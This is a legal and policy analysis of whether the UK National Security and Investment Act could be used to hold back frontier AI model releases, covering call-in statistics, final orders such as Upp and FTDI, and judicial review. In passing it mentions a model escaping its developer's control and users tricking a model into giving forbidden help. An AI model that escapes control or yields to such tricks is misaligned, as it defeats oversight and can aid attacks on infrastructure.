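A developer's internal use of its own model seems to fall outside the Act, because training a model creates a new asset rather than taking over someone else's. The developer arguably acquires rights in the model by creating it, as an author acquires copyright, but if that counted as a trigger event, so would almost every invention in the country. The position changes if the developer gives the weights to another company, even one in the same group, because the recipient then gains a right to use them.

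### Making buyers of model weights notify

Ministers could partly establish a release hold without a new Act. Section 6(6) lets them make regulations that treat gaining control of a specified kind of asset as a notifiable acquisition. They might specify the weights of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

The main obstacle is that the duty to notify would fall on the person gaining control, and in a release that is the customer. If paid access counted as control, a developer could launch a model to 10,000 businesses without having to notify anyone itself, while each business would need approval before signing up. The Investment Security Unit received only 1,324 notifications in 2025–26, according to Mondaq.

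Regulations can exempt acquirers with particular characteristics, and ministers could use these exemptions to reduce the number of notifications. Regulations can also make consequential changes to the rest of the Act, but moving the duty to notify from the customer to the developer would probably be too large a change to count as consequential, so it would need primary legislation.

Narrower regulations might work if they covered businesses that receive a copy of the weights and left out everyone who uses the model online. Cloud companies and other large partners would then need approval before receiving the weights, which often happens before a wider release. Publishing the weights would remain a problem, because the developer does not know who will download them. If ministers tried to cover publication anyway, a developer might persuade a court that ministers were using a law about acquisitions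 to regulate products.

### Risk from the recipient and risk from the model

Even if paid access counts as gaining control, the Act still requires a risk that arises from the change of control. That test works well if the customer is a front for a hostile intelligence service, but badly if the model would help anyone attack a power station, because the first customer may be harmless and, once thousands have access, one more adds very little to the risk.

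The government focuses less on who the buyer is than this objection implies. Spacie identifies three broad harms it tries to prevent: disruption or dependency affecting critical infrastructure, damage to British defence and intelligence capabilities, and transfers of capability that would help a potential adversary. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would make its capabilities available to every adversary at once. Spacie also notes that ministers impose remedies on British and allied buyers where the risks justify it. In the Birmingham case, the buyer was Norwegian, but the stated concern was still the security of technology for making advanced chips.

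Ministers can therefore consider the harm an asset might do in the wrong hands, but they must connect that danger to someone gaining control of the asset. This requirement excludes a model that causes harm while only its developer is running it, or one that escapes its developer's control.

The minister can call in each trigger event only once. This causes a different problem, because developers often replace the model behind a service without changing the customer's contract. If the contract already covers later versions, the customer acquires no new right when a more capable version replaces the old one, so there may be no new trigger event and no second chance to review the model. If each version instead counts as a new asset, every update produces a new trigger event for every business customer, which would be far too many for the minister to consider.

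It is hard to define which changes matter. After consulting on the AI sector, the government agreed to exclude "certain modifications" but had not settled the wording when it published its response.

### What voidness would do to a release

Only a notifiable acquisition can be void, so at present the Act would not make any of these releases void. If ministers used section 6(6) to make acquisitions of model weights or access notifiable, the effect would depend on how the developer had released the model.

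Voidness could put real pressure on developers that sell access to a model to get approval first. If the customer's right to use the model had never taken legal effect, the customer might be unable to make the developer provide the service, and the developer might be unable to collect its fees. A large company would be reluctant to build products on such a contract, and its lawyers would probably ask for proof of approval before signing. A developer offering free access would face much less pressure, since it would have no fees to lose and few users would expect to enforce the contract.

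Voidness would have much less effect on published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A business might lose its licence, and with it a defence against an infringement claim, but a developer that chose to publish the model would have little reason to sue. At most, a final order might require businesses the minister knew about to delete their copies.

Some licences for published models forbid dangerous uses. If such a licence were void, the user's promise to respect those limits might be void too, which would remove a safeguard. Prosecution would be a poor substitute, because the recipient commits the offence of completing a notifiable acquisition without approval, and the developer that published the weights might not have committed it.

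### Developers based abroad

Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models, as Smith points out, so the Act's usefulness for holding back a release would depend largely on how far it reaches foreign companies and assets held overseas. It can apply to both, but only if they have a link to the UK.

A foreign company has the necessary link to the UK if it carries on activities there or supplies goods or services to people there. Selling subscriptions to British customers would be enough for a minister to call in a purchase of the company. The duty to notify is narrower and applies to an overseas company only if it carries on one of the listed activities in the UK. A US developer with a London laboratory researching AI for cyber security would meet that condition, but one with only customers in Britain probably would not. According to the law firm Ashurst's *Quickguide UK National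 Security and Investment Control Regime*, a UK stock-market listing or British investors would probably not be enough on their own to establish the link.

Model weights, wherever they are stored, have the necessary link to the UK if someone uses them in connection with activities there or with supplying goods or services to people there. For example, weights on a server in California qualify if the developer uses them to serve British customers.

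The link to the UK is less certain before launch, which is when a release hold would have to apply. A new model that nobody has used in connection with the UK may not qualify yet, although the minister could argue that the planned launch would create the link. If AISI had tested the model in Britain, that might be enough, which would give developers a reason to refuse AISI early access.

Regulations that made acquisitions of weights notifiable would need a closer link to the UK, because section 6(7) would limit them to weights that someone uses in connection with specified activities in the UK. Supplying British customers from abroad would not meet this test by itself, but the customers' own activities might.

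The Act can also apply to technology leaving the country. Ashurst notes that the government updated its guidance in May 2024 to explain that outward investment can count as an acquisition, for example if a company transfers technology and expertise to a joint venture overseas. A British developer that contributed model weights to a foreign joint venture could therefore face a call-in.

An order can govern what a foreign company does abroad only if the company carries on business in the UK, so a link to the UK may not be enough for an order to bind the developer. A US company that sells access to British customers probably meets this test. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights on a website and has no British business probably does not, so the minister could act only against people in Britain who had downloaded the model.

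The clause that the government tabled for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also reach foreign developers. On Smith's reading, a developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model or builds on its open weights. The government's power over the developer would then come from British reliance on the model and would not require an acquisition.

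## Official statistics: how many deals are held and for how long

The Act requires ministers to report each year on how they have used it. The fifth annual report to Parliament, which the Cabinet Office published on 14 July 2026, covers April 2025 to March 2026. It records that the government received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 deals and made nine final orders, one of which blocked a deal. Most buyers got approval at the first stage, usually within about eight weeks of giving notice, but a few waited for months.

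### Notifications, call-ins and orders since 2022

The figures below for the Act's four full years of operation come from two legal commentaries on the annual reports, Charles Russell Speechlys' *The National Security and Investment Act, Five Years On* and Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions*.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 865 | 906 | 1,143 | 1,324 |
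| Notified deals reviewed | 757 or 766 | 847 | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Notified deals called in | 55 | 37 | 49 | 54 |
| Share of reviewed deals called in | 7% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Other deals called in | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Total call-ins | 65 | 41 | 56 | 60 |
| Deals withdrawn after call-in | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Final orders | 15 | 5 | 17 | 9 |

The commentaries differ on the number of reviews in 2022–23, probably because the Cabinet Office has since revised some of its older figures.

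Notifications grew by 46 per cent between 2023–24 and 2025–26, but the share of reviewed deals that the government called in for a full assessment hardly changed. Before the Act took effect, the government expected 1,000 to 1,800 notifications and about 100 call-ins a year. It predicted notifications well but overestimated call-ins, which have averaged about 55 a year according to Mondaq's five-year review of the Act.

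The official figures support a count of six deals called in without a notification in 2025–26, although *UK FDI*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, gives four. The government called in 4.4 per cent of the 1,220 notified deals it reviewed, or 54, which leaves six of the 60 call-ins. Other firms count 42 retrospective validation applications, while White & Case counts 44. Only 42 gives the official total when added to the 1,135 mandatory and 147 voluntary notifications.

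The government finished assessing 53 deals in 2025–26, some of which it had called in the year before. It made final orders on nine, letting eight go ahead on conditions, and ended the other 44 assessments without an order. Charles Russell Speechlys counts all 44 as cleared, a rate of 83 per cent. But Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that the parties withdrew four of those deals, so the government cleared 40 of the 53, or 75 per cent.

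Five of the nine final orders concerned deals for which nobody had given notice beforehand. The government's market monitoring had found six such deals, and three of them ended in final orders, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that two more final orders followed retrospective applications. Nine orders are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an AI authority would need some way to find models that developers had not submitted.

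### AI's share of the call-ins

AI featured in 15 per cent of call-ins in 2023–24, 21 per cent in 2024–25 and 7 per cent in 2025–26, according to Baker McKenzie. Those percentages correspond to about six, 12 and four deals.

Sector shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one deal can belong to several sectors. If a buyer acquires a company that writes AI software for military drones, the government may count the purchase under AI, defence, and military and dual-use goods. In 2025–26, defence featured in 47 per cent of call-ins, military and dual-use goods in 33 per cent, critical suppliers to government in 33 per cent and data infrastructure in 30 per cent.

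Seven per cent of the deals the government called in involved AI. This does not show how often it calls in AI deals, because that calculation also requires the number of AI deals it reviewed.

The government has cleared most of the AI deals it assessed in full. In 2024–25, ten of the 35 assessments that ended without an order involved AI, according to the fourth annual report to the UK Parliament. At least one AI deal received a final order that year. Baker McKenzie's breakdown of 2025–26 final orders by sector lists none for AI.

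The fall from 12 call-ins to four is too small to support much of a conclusion, since a handful of purchases could account for it. AI also fell from fourth to sixth among sectors ranked by notifications, which A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* describes as surprising given how many AI deals there were. The planned narrowing of the AI sector's definition cannot explain either change, because the old definition still applied.

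### How long each stage takes

The annual reports measure time in two ways. Statutory working days leave out time when the clock is stopped while the government waits for information. "Calendar working days" include that time but still leave out weekends and bank holidays. The table gives medians, with calendar working days in brackets where the two differ. The earlier column comes from the fourth annual report and the later one from Dechert and Clifford Chance.

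| Stage | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notice to acceptance | 7 | 11 |
| Acceptance to call-in, mandatory notices | 29 | 29 |
| Call-in to clearance | 24 (40) | 24 (47) |
| Call-in to final order | 70 (100) | 69 (97) |
| Notice to final order | 103 (136) | 99 (122) |

Law firms give different lengths for a full review, partly because they start counting at different points. Dechert counts 97 days from the call-in, while Clifford Chance counts 122 from the original notice. Another cause is ambiguity about whether the figures are in calendar days or working days. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the time from call-in to final order as 97 calendar days, which would be about 14 weeks. The summary of the fourth report also says "calendar days", but its tables label the figures "calendar working days". If they are working days, 97 days is more than 19 weeks.

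Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) estimates that complex deals take about 110 working days, which it converts to three and a half to four months, but 110 working days is about five months. The same confusion may explain this estimate. Clifford Chance's figure is the most useful for planning a deal because it covers the whole wait. A buyer whose deal ended in a final order typically waited 122 working days, or just over 24 weeks.

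Deals that the government called in and then cleared took a median of 24 days excluding the time when the review clock was stopped, and 47 days including it. This suggests that the clock was stopped for almost as long as it ran.

The fourth report does not give an equivalent figure for deals that the government cleared without calling them in. The 29-day median applies only to deals that it called in. Paul, Weiss uses 29 days as the time the government takes to confirm that it has no concerns, and so puts the wait at about two months. The Cabinet Office says only that the government decided every case within the 30 working days allowed, so many harmless deals may have cleared sooner.

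Acceptance of notifications, which has no statutory deadline, has slowed the most. Between 2024–25 and 2025–26, notifications rose by 16 per cent, but the median time to accept a mandatory one rose by 57 per cent. The median rose from eight to 13 days for voluntary notifications and from six to ten days for retrospective applications. At the end of the year, 78 notifications were awaiting acceptance or rejection, up from 33 a year earlier, according to Dechert. A&O Shearman reports that the day after publishing these figures, the government removed from its guidance the target of accepting notifications within five working days.

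An AI authority could face the same kind of queue if the law set a deadline for its review but none for accepting a developer's application. The authority could then meet every deadline while developers waited longer each year.

In 2025–26, most of the deals the government cleared after a call-in needed no extension. It used the additional 45-working-day period 18 times and agreed a further voluntary extension with the buyer three times.

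### Interim orders, missed notifications and penalties

The annual reports do not appear to count interim orders. The fourth report's statistics include no such figure, and none of the law firms mentions one for the fifth. This is a serious gap for a comparison with AI, because an interim order is the Act's closest equivalent to a hold on a release. The published figures do not show how often ministers make these orders, how long the orders last or how often ministers lift them without taking further action.

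Buyers made 42 retrospective validation applications in 2025–26, down from 55 in 2024–25. The figure for 2023–24 was 33, according to Wedlake Bell's *Government scrutiny of inward investment three years on*. In each of the past two years, the government called in only one deal after such an application, so most late applications involved deals that did not worry ministers.

The government identified 42 potential offences of completing a notifiable acquisition without approval in 2025–26, and 60 the year before. It imposed no penalties in either year and instead required the parties to give assurances that they would not do it again. White & Case notes that nobody has been penalised for failing to notify since the Act took effect.

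Leniency is understandable if a buyer has overlooked a form and the deal was harmless. But it means nobody has yet tested whether the Act's large fines would stop a company that decided to ignore a hold. An AI authority could not assume that developers would obey holds just because buyers of companies mostly do.

### A timetable for a model release

The table applies the Act's timetable to a hypothetical rule requiring developers to notify a UK authority before launching a frontier model. It uses the median acceptance time for 2025–26 and, for each later stage, the longest period the Act allows without the buyer's consent.

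| Stage | Working days | Total so far | Weeks since notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the notice | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Initial review | 30 | 41 | 8 |
| Initial assessment after a call-in | 30 | 71 | 14 |
| Additional period | 45 | 116 | 23 |

Bank holidays and requests for information during the assessment would add to the 116 days. But most models would not need the whole period if the authority worked as fast as the Investment Security Unit. The medians for acceptance, call-in and clearance add up to about 87 working days, or 17 weeks, for a model that the authority called in and then cleared. Adding medians is only an approximation, but for 2024–25 it gives 76 days, close to the 74 that the government measured.

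These delays are long by the AI industry's standards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that models topping its capabilities index kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A model held for the full 23 weeks could be three places behind the leader by the time it reached British customers. A model cleared at the first stage might also lose its lead if the authority took the full eight weeks.

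The delay would matter less if every developer faced it, because rivals' newer models would be delayed too. A model can also remain useful and profitable long after a better one comes out. But British customers would still be using older models than their competitors abroad.

A developer could also reduce the delay by notifying the authority during its final tests, much as parties to a takeover can notify while they are still arranging finance. If the model then changed, the authority might have to repeat some of its work on the finished version.

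It is uncertain how long the technical work takes. AISI does not appear to publish how long its pre-release tests last, so there is no official British figure to compare with the 30 working days of an initial review. Most of the Act's timetable would be unnecessary for AI if the tests take a week or two, but if officials need several months to find out what a model can do, 30 working days would be too short for a first decision on all but the simplest cases.

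### How many models would need a full review

Supporters of a release hold could cite the Act's first-stage clearance rate of 95.6 per cent as evidence that a hold need not be a heavy burden. Every developer would have to notify the authority, but it would let nearly all of them go ahead after a short check. If the authority received 40 models a year and called them in at the same rate as under the Act, it would examine about two closely.

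But the clearance rate is high partly because the duty to notify is broad. Defence accounted for 58 per cent of notifications in 2025–26, and White & Case notes that the sector's definition can cover even indirect subcontractors of the Ministry of Defence. The duty also applies to transfers within a corporate group. Many of these deals were never likely to raise security concerns, whereas a hold on frontier models would apply only to systems the law had identified as potentially dangerous.

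Deals with Chinese buyers may be a better guide, since officials regard them as riskier from the start. According to Baker McKenzie, buyers linked to China featured in about 2 per cent of accepted notifications in 2025–26 and 30 per cent of call-ins. That is about 25 of the 1,242 accepted notifications, and about 18 call-ins. Even if all six deals called in without a notification had a Chinese buyer, the government would still have called in about half of the notified deals with Chinese buyers. The percentages are rounded, so the true proportion could be somewhat lower or much higher, but it was far above 4.4 per cent.

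Frontier models might need full reviews at least as often, because each new one may have abilities that no earlier model had. If the authority examined all 40 in full, its caseload would be two-thirds the number of deals the government called in last year. A body with enough specialists could manage that, but nearly every developer would wait months. Full reviews need not lead to many prohibitions, though. In 2025–26, buyers linked to China featured in about 14 assessments that ended without an order and in only three final orders.

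The burden would therefore depend mainly on which releases the law covered. If developers had to notify every update, the authority would receive many notices and could clear most of them quickly, much as the Investment Security Unit does with defence subcontractors. If they had to notify only when a model was clearly more capable than any the authority had already examined, it would receive few notices and would probably want to review each in full.

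### Deterred deals and wrong decisions

The annual reports count the deals that parties withdrew after a call-in, but not the ones they gave up earlier or never proposed. The share of call-ins with a Chinese buyer fell from 41 per cent in 2023–24 to 30 per cent in 2025–26. Baker McKenzie suggests this may reflect less interest in investing in Britain under the Act rather than gentler treatment by ministers. If so, the Act affects more deals than the nine final orders suggest. Nobody knows how many of those lost deals would have been dangerous and how many harmless.

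A release hold could have a similar effect even if the authority never refused a model. A developer might keep a model out of Britain to avoid the paperwork, or decide not to build a dangerous feature because it expected a refusal. Neither decision would appear in the official figures.

The statistics also cannot show whether ministers made the right decisions. Final orders and withdrawals together affected about 1 per cent of the deals reviewed in 2025–26. Mondaq's commentary on the annual report describes this as the lowest rate since the Act took effect and offers two possible explanations, that there were fewer risky deals or that the duty to notify is catching too many harmless ones. A&O Shearman suggests that ministers may be intervening less because they want economic growth. The number of final orders has varied from year to year, from 15 to five to 17 to nine, so one low year is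 weak evidence for any of these explanations.

Outsiders have little information for judging individual cases. The government publishes a summary of each final order, but Dechert complains that the annual report does not explain which security concerns led to particular call-ins. Mistakes are also hard to detect, because the harm from a wrongly cleared deal might take years to appear or remain secret, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a blocked deal had gone ahead.

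The UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 Notifiable Acquisition* reviewed the rules on which deals buyers must notify, and concluded that they largely identified high-risk activities without placing disproportionate burdens on businesses. The review relied heavily on three years of the same statistics, together with responses to a call for evidence. Those sources can show how much work the rules create and whether businesses understand them. They are much weaker evidence that the rules catch the dangerous deals, because the statistics measure danger only by the government's own decisions to intervene.

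## Orders and court judgments: what ministers have stopped and how it was reviewed

The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) lists deals that ministers blocked, reversed or allowed on conditions. These include a stake in BT, the University of Liverpool's joint venture with a Chinese company, and a battery storage site. Only two buyers, LetterOne and FTDI Holding, appear to have taken a challenge to judgment, and both lost.

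### Three forced sales and a blocked licence

| Deal | Date of order | Stated risk | Remedy | Time since completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Manchester's licence of vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company | 20 July 2022 | Someone could use the technology to build military or technological capabilities that endanger the UK | Licence prohibited | None, because the order came first |
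| Nexperia's purchase of Newport Wafer Fab | 16 November 2022 | Loss of British capability in advanced chips, and access to expertise at nearby firms | Sale of at least 86 per cent | 16 months |
| LetterOne's purchase of Upp | 19 December 2022 | Russia could put pressure on the owners of a growing broadband network | Sale of 100 per cent | 23 months |
| FTDI Holding's purchase of FTDI | 5 November 2024 | Transfer of chip technology to China, and disruption of critical national infrastructure | Sale of the whole 80.2 per cent stake | 35 months |

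The Manchester case is the closest of the four to an AI release, because nobody was buying a company. The university planned to license know-how for vision chips, which process an image on the sensor itself, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. Ministers stopped the transfer, but the university kept its technology. They were concerned about what someone might build with it, which is also a common worry about frontier models. The government later varied the order, so ministers may revise even a prohibition.

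Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, already owned 14 per cent of the Newport plant in South Wales when it bought the rest in July 2021. The government was concerned partly about work the plant might do in future. A subsidiary of the American firm Vishay bought the plant in 2024, and the index records a final order on that purchase too.

The High Court's judgment on LetterOne's challenge, *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), gives a much fuller account of the Upp case than any public notice could. In January 2021 LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, paid £100 for a company with no operations. It renamed the company Upp and invested £143.7 million in bringing fibre broadband to the east of England. A month before the purchase, a senior official told the group that she could not imagine ministers calling in the deal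 for review.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the government's view, and Britain imposed sanctions on four of the five founders. LetterOne barred the two sanctioned founders who still held shares from its offices and computer systems. The other two had sold their shares to the fifth founder, but apparently lent him the money and kept a right to buy them back within ten years. Officials doubted that the separation would outlast the sanctions. They feared that Russia could use the owners to obtain customer data, disrupt the network or influence Upp's strategy.

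The official's earlier reassurance did not bind the minister, and LetterOne did not claim that it did. Informal clearance from AISI to a developer would probably not bind ministers either, unless the law made it binding.

FTDI, a company registered in Scotland, designs chips that connect devices by USB. In December 2021 a holding company owned by five Chinese funds bought 80.2 per cent of it. The funds' general partner is JAC Capital, a state-backed private equity firm. According to the High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), officials told the parties in May 2024 about one risk, the transfer of British chip technology to China. In August they added a second, that JAC Capital could use its control of FTDI to disrupt infrastructure containing FTDI's products.

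By October, officials had concluded that an order based on the technology transfer would be neither necessary nor proportionate. They recommended a sale solely because of the infrastructure risk, and the Treasury disagreed even with that. The order still listed both risks, so anyone reading it would have thought the technology transfer was half of the case against the deal.

Both assessments took far longer than the 75 working days that the Act allows without the buyer's consent. LetterOne waited seven and a half months from call-in to final order, and FTDI Holding waited eleven and a half. The minister extended LetterOne's initial 30-working-day period more than five months after it began, presumably because demands for information had paused the count of days.

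These two cases also give some idea of how long interim orders last, which the official statistics do not. The minister made Upp's order on the day of the call-in and FTDI's six months into the assessment. Unless the minister lifted them early, Upp's lasted about seven and a half months and FTDI's about five and a half. Upp could stay in business during that time, but a developer could earn nothing from a model it was not allowed to release.

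The index does not show which deal ministers blocked in 2025–26, because its titles use the same wording for prohibitions and conditions. It also does not show which 2024–25 order was in the AI sector. None of the companies it names develops frontier models, so ministers' use of the Act against such a developer remains untested.

### Conditions short of a sale

Before ordering the sale of Upp, the minister considered a package of conditions that officials called Remedy B. They had drawn it up partly from LetterOne's proposals. The High Court's judgment lists the package's terms, and the last column of the table suggests how each type might apply to an AI model.

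| Type of condition | Proposal for Upp | Possible use for a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | LetterOne's representatives could see only listed information and could not enter sensitive sites | Offer the model only to approved customers, or withhold its most dangerous functions |
| Information security | An approved auditor would check the security of the network | Check the protection of the weights before launch |
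| Monitoring | An approved auditor would report on compliance twice a year, alongside an internal security committee and an independent whistleblowing channel | Report misuse to the authority and let staff raise concerns with an outsider |
| Location | Critical equipment would stay in the UK | Keep the weights on specified, secure computers |
| Governance | The government would approve directors, and Upp would need LetterOne's consent for fewer decisions | Little, unless the danger comes from the developer's owners |

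Ministers have imposed similar conditions in other cases. When they allowed Vodafone and Three to merge their UK networks in 2024, they required a national security committee inside the merged company. Orders to sell also involve monitoring. The order to FTDI Holding required compliance statements, a trustee to monitor the company and another to handle the sale.

Most of these conditions would suit a model that its developer offers as an online service. If the developer planned to publish the weights, an authority could require a security check or the removal of a dangerous ability first, but access limits and monitoring would not work after publication.

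Officials rejected Remedy B for Upp partly because LetterOne would still have owned the company. Two telecoms specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, concluded that the package would not meaningfully reduce the risk. The judge accepted that Upp would have obeyed the rules, but a hostile state trying to exploit its owners would not have. Conditions on an AI developer have the same weakness, because a user could trick the model into giving forbidden help even if the developer kept every promise.

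The conditions would also have created ongoing work for the government. Even with an independent auditor, officials expected to review Upp's activities at least every three months. An authority that approved many model releases with conditions would need enough staff to keep checking all of them.

The rule that the government can call in a deal only once also influenced officials. They advised that the government would have no other chance to review the purchase if the sanctions ended and the owners regained control. That made a permanent sale more attractive than conditions that might fail later. An AI authority that could reopen its decisions could be more lenient at first.

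### Bringing a claim within 28 days

A company that objects to a final order has to apply for judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister acted lawfully but does not make the decision again. Section 49 gives the company 28 days to file its claim, starting the day after the grounds for it first arise. Judicial review claims in England and Wales must generally be filed promptly and within three months.

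LetterOne and FTDI Holding both filed on the last day of the 28-day limit, which suggests the limit is tight even for companies with experienced lawyers. A court can accept a later claim only in exceptional circumstances. The judges in FTDI's case said they would have allowed a late challenge to the call-in notice, because the company could not have known at the time how much officials had found out in 2022. An AI developer might need the same exception if it learned only during a lawsuit how the authority had tested its model.

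Filing a claim does not suspend the order. FTDI Holding was the first company to ask for a suspension, according to Linklaters' *UK court rejects first request for interim relief* (2025). The court applied the principles that govern temporary injunctions in ordinary civil cases, according to DWF's *UK High Court refuses first ever request for interim relief*. In broad terms, the court asks whether the claim raises a serious issue and whether wrongly suspending the order would be worse than wrongly leaving it in force. The judges refused because a delay would "prolong the period of the risk", as reported in Capacity's *High Court orders Chinese firm to sell majority stake*. They arranged a faster hearing instead.

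The court ruled on FTDI Holding's challenge in July 2025, less than nine months after the order. LetterOne waited 23 months for its judgment and had sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 more than a year before it lost the case.

A court would probably be even less willing to suspend a hold on publishing model weights, because publication is irreversible. But a developer that won its case after nine months might have an outdated model by then, so the right to go to court would be worth much less to it than to the owner of a broadband network.

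### What the judges decided for themselves

LetterOne accepted that its purchase of Upp had created a risk to national security. It argued that the minister should have imposed conditions instead of ordering a sale, had overlooked other legal powers over telecoms companies, had followed an unfair procedure and should have ensured full compensation. The High Court rejected every argument.

Mrs Justice Farbey gave several reasons for respecting the minister's assessment. Parliament had made ministers responsible for assessing security risks. The Investment Security Unit had no expertise of its own in broadband networks, as LetterOne pointed out, but it could consult specialists elsewhere in government, which a court could not. A mistake could endanger the public, so the decision belonged to someone voters could remove. In this case the minister had decided personally, after three other Secretaries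 of State sent him their views.

A forced sale interferes with the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights, so the judges also had to consider whether it was proportionate. Among other things, they had to ask whether a milder measure would have worked as well and whether the benefit justified the harm to the owner. Judges must answer these questions themselves but give great weight to the minister's view. The FTDI judges quoted Farbey's remark that this test differs little in practice from asking only whether the minister acted rationally.

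Even so, the High Court did more in FTDI's case than accept the minister's view. It accepted that conditions on FTDI's management would reduce the risk, and paid particular attention to whether they would reduce it enough. Mr Justice Butcher agreed with the minister, so far as he was competent to judge, that only a sale would reduce the risk enough.

The judges were much more independent in deciding whether the minister had called in the deal within six months of becoming aware of it. In 2022, a case worker in the Investment Security Unit had seen the public record of FTDI's new owner, but she was investigating a different Chinese company that was thought to be buying FTDI. The unit did not recognise FTDI Holding's purchase as a possible case until 23 May 2023, and sent the call-in notice on 22 November, the last permitted day.

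The government argued that only the minister's personal knowledge counted, and that he had learned of the purchase two days before the notice. The judges let FTDI Holding's lawyers cross-examine two officials, which is rare in judicial review. They rejected the government's argument and held that the unit's knowledge counts as the minister's. But they held that officials are "aware" of a deal only once they realise it may need investigating under the Act, so the notice was in time.

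FTDI Holding won on one point, the minister's duty to give reasons. Butcher called the reasons in the order "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive" and found that the minister had breached that duty. He left the order in force because briefing papers showed that the minister had proper reasons for making it.

### Evidence the companies could not see

In each case the government relied on secret material, under a procedure set up by the Justice and Security Act 2013. The company and its lawyers saw only the "open" evidence, which included summaries of some secret documents, and had to leave the room during the closed parts of the hearing. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argued for the company's interests in its absence, but they generally may not discuss the secret material with the company.

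In each case, the court gave a secret judgment as well as a public one. Farbey reached her conclusions on the open evidence and said that the secret evidence supported them. In FTDI's case, the judges considered both open and secret evidence in deciding whether the order was proportionate.

Court supervision did improve the information the companies received. The government had presented some of its summaries to LetterOne as if they were complete original documents, until another judge, Mr Justice Swift, criticised the practice. He also had the government explain how the National Cyber Security Centre had assessed Remedy B, but he refused to order disclosure of the underlying exchanges between the centre and the department.

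LetterOne complained that it received even the summaries only after it sued. It argued that if the government could release them during the case, it could have done so before the decision, when LetterOne might have used them to suggest better conditions. Farbey replied that the law requires a fair procedure but not the best possible one. LetterOne had learned the outline of the risk and had made three sets of written representations.

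She noted that the minister could have sent out provisional findings for comment, as the Competition and Markets Authority does, but did not have to. Parliament could require an AI authority to send out its provisional findings for comment, except for material that must stay secret.

### The appeal over compensation

LetterOne was allowed to appeal only on compensation. It had planned to keep Upp until at least 2028, by which time it expected annual revenue to reach £93 million. Instead it had to sell early, for less than it had invested, to buyers who knew it had no choice. The minister had also refused its request for financial assistance. Its lawyers argued that the sale itself protected national security, so the government could have covered the loss without endangering anyone.

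*L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, published on 28 November 2025, was the Court of Appeal's first ruling on the Act. The judges assessed proportionality afresh and used no secret evidence. Under the case law they cited, the state must normally pay an owner an amount reasonably related to the value of the property it takes, but it need not always pay full market value.

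New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2025) records that the court dismissed the appeal. According to LexisNexis' *A1P1 and NSIA 2021 divestment* (2025), companies forced to sell should now expect little chance of compensation beyond the sale proceeds. It is unclear whether LetterOne sought to appeal to the Supreme Court, or whether FTDI Holding appealed against its own defeat.

A developer would probably have a weaker claim to compensation than LetterOne did. The law distinguishes taking property from controlling its use, although the boundary is not sharp. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier judgment by Lord Carnwath, who said that controls do not normally require compensation even if they cause serious financial loss. A temporary hold would look more like a control, because the developer would keep its model.

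### Whether ministers face enough scrutiny

Lawyers on the companies' side think these judgments show that orders are almost impossible to overturn. Akin's *Challenging Final Orders Under the NSIA* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether a challenge is "merely difficult, or impossible". Akin represented LetterOne, so it is not neutral, but Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds Government order to divest in first judgment* (2024) also stresses how far courts defer to the government on national security. Forsters' *2:nil*, another law firm's commentary, adds that companies can challenge orders only on judicial review grounds.

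The government's best answer is that publishing its evidence could create the danger it is trying to prevent. Naming the infrastructure that relied on FTDI's chips would give an attacker a list of targets. This is a good reason to keep details secret, but it does not explain why FTDI's order contained so little reasoning. The minister may leave sensitive reasons out of the company's copy, but the original order contained no more than FTDI's copy did.

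Secrecy also does not explain why the order listed a risk that officials had decided not to act on, since an accurate statement would have been shorter and revealed less. The episode suggests that the brief public notices can mislead readers about why ministers acted, even when the decision is lawful.

Ministers are also accountable to Parliament. The minister wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on the day he ordered the sale of Upp, and the government publishes an annual report on the Act. MPs can question ministers about both, but no committee can cancel an order, and the letter about Upp came too late to influence the decision.

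While the Bill was before Parliament in 2021, members of the House of Lords sought closer oversight by trying to give a role to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material. The government refused and left scrutiny to the business committee, which depends on ministers to share anything sensitive. That committee's successor, the Business and Trade Committee, reported on economic security in November 2025.

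From 2023 the business committee had to scrutinise decisions taken in the Cabinet Office, a department it did not oversee. Since the Investment Security Unit changed departments in July 2026, the minister who decides cases has belonged to the department the committee oversees. That should make questioning easier, but it does not give MPs the evidence behind the decisions.

Parliamentary scrutiny is therefore better suited to finding patterns, such as slow decisions or vague notices, than to correcting a mistake in a single case. If an authority held back an AI model, a small committee with access to classified test results could provide some of the missing review of individual cases. It could check whether the authority's conclusions followed from its tests without publishing how to misuse the model.

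### What an AI developer could contest

Suppose a minister held back a model because classified tests showed that it could plan an attack on the electricity grid. Judging by these cases, the developer could get a thorough hearing on whether the law covered the release, whether the minister had met the deadlines and whether the order gave proper reasons. The developer would find it much harder to persuade a court that the minister had misjudged the danger.

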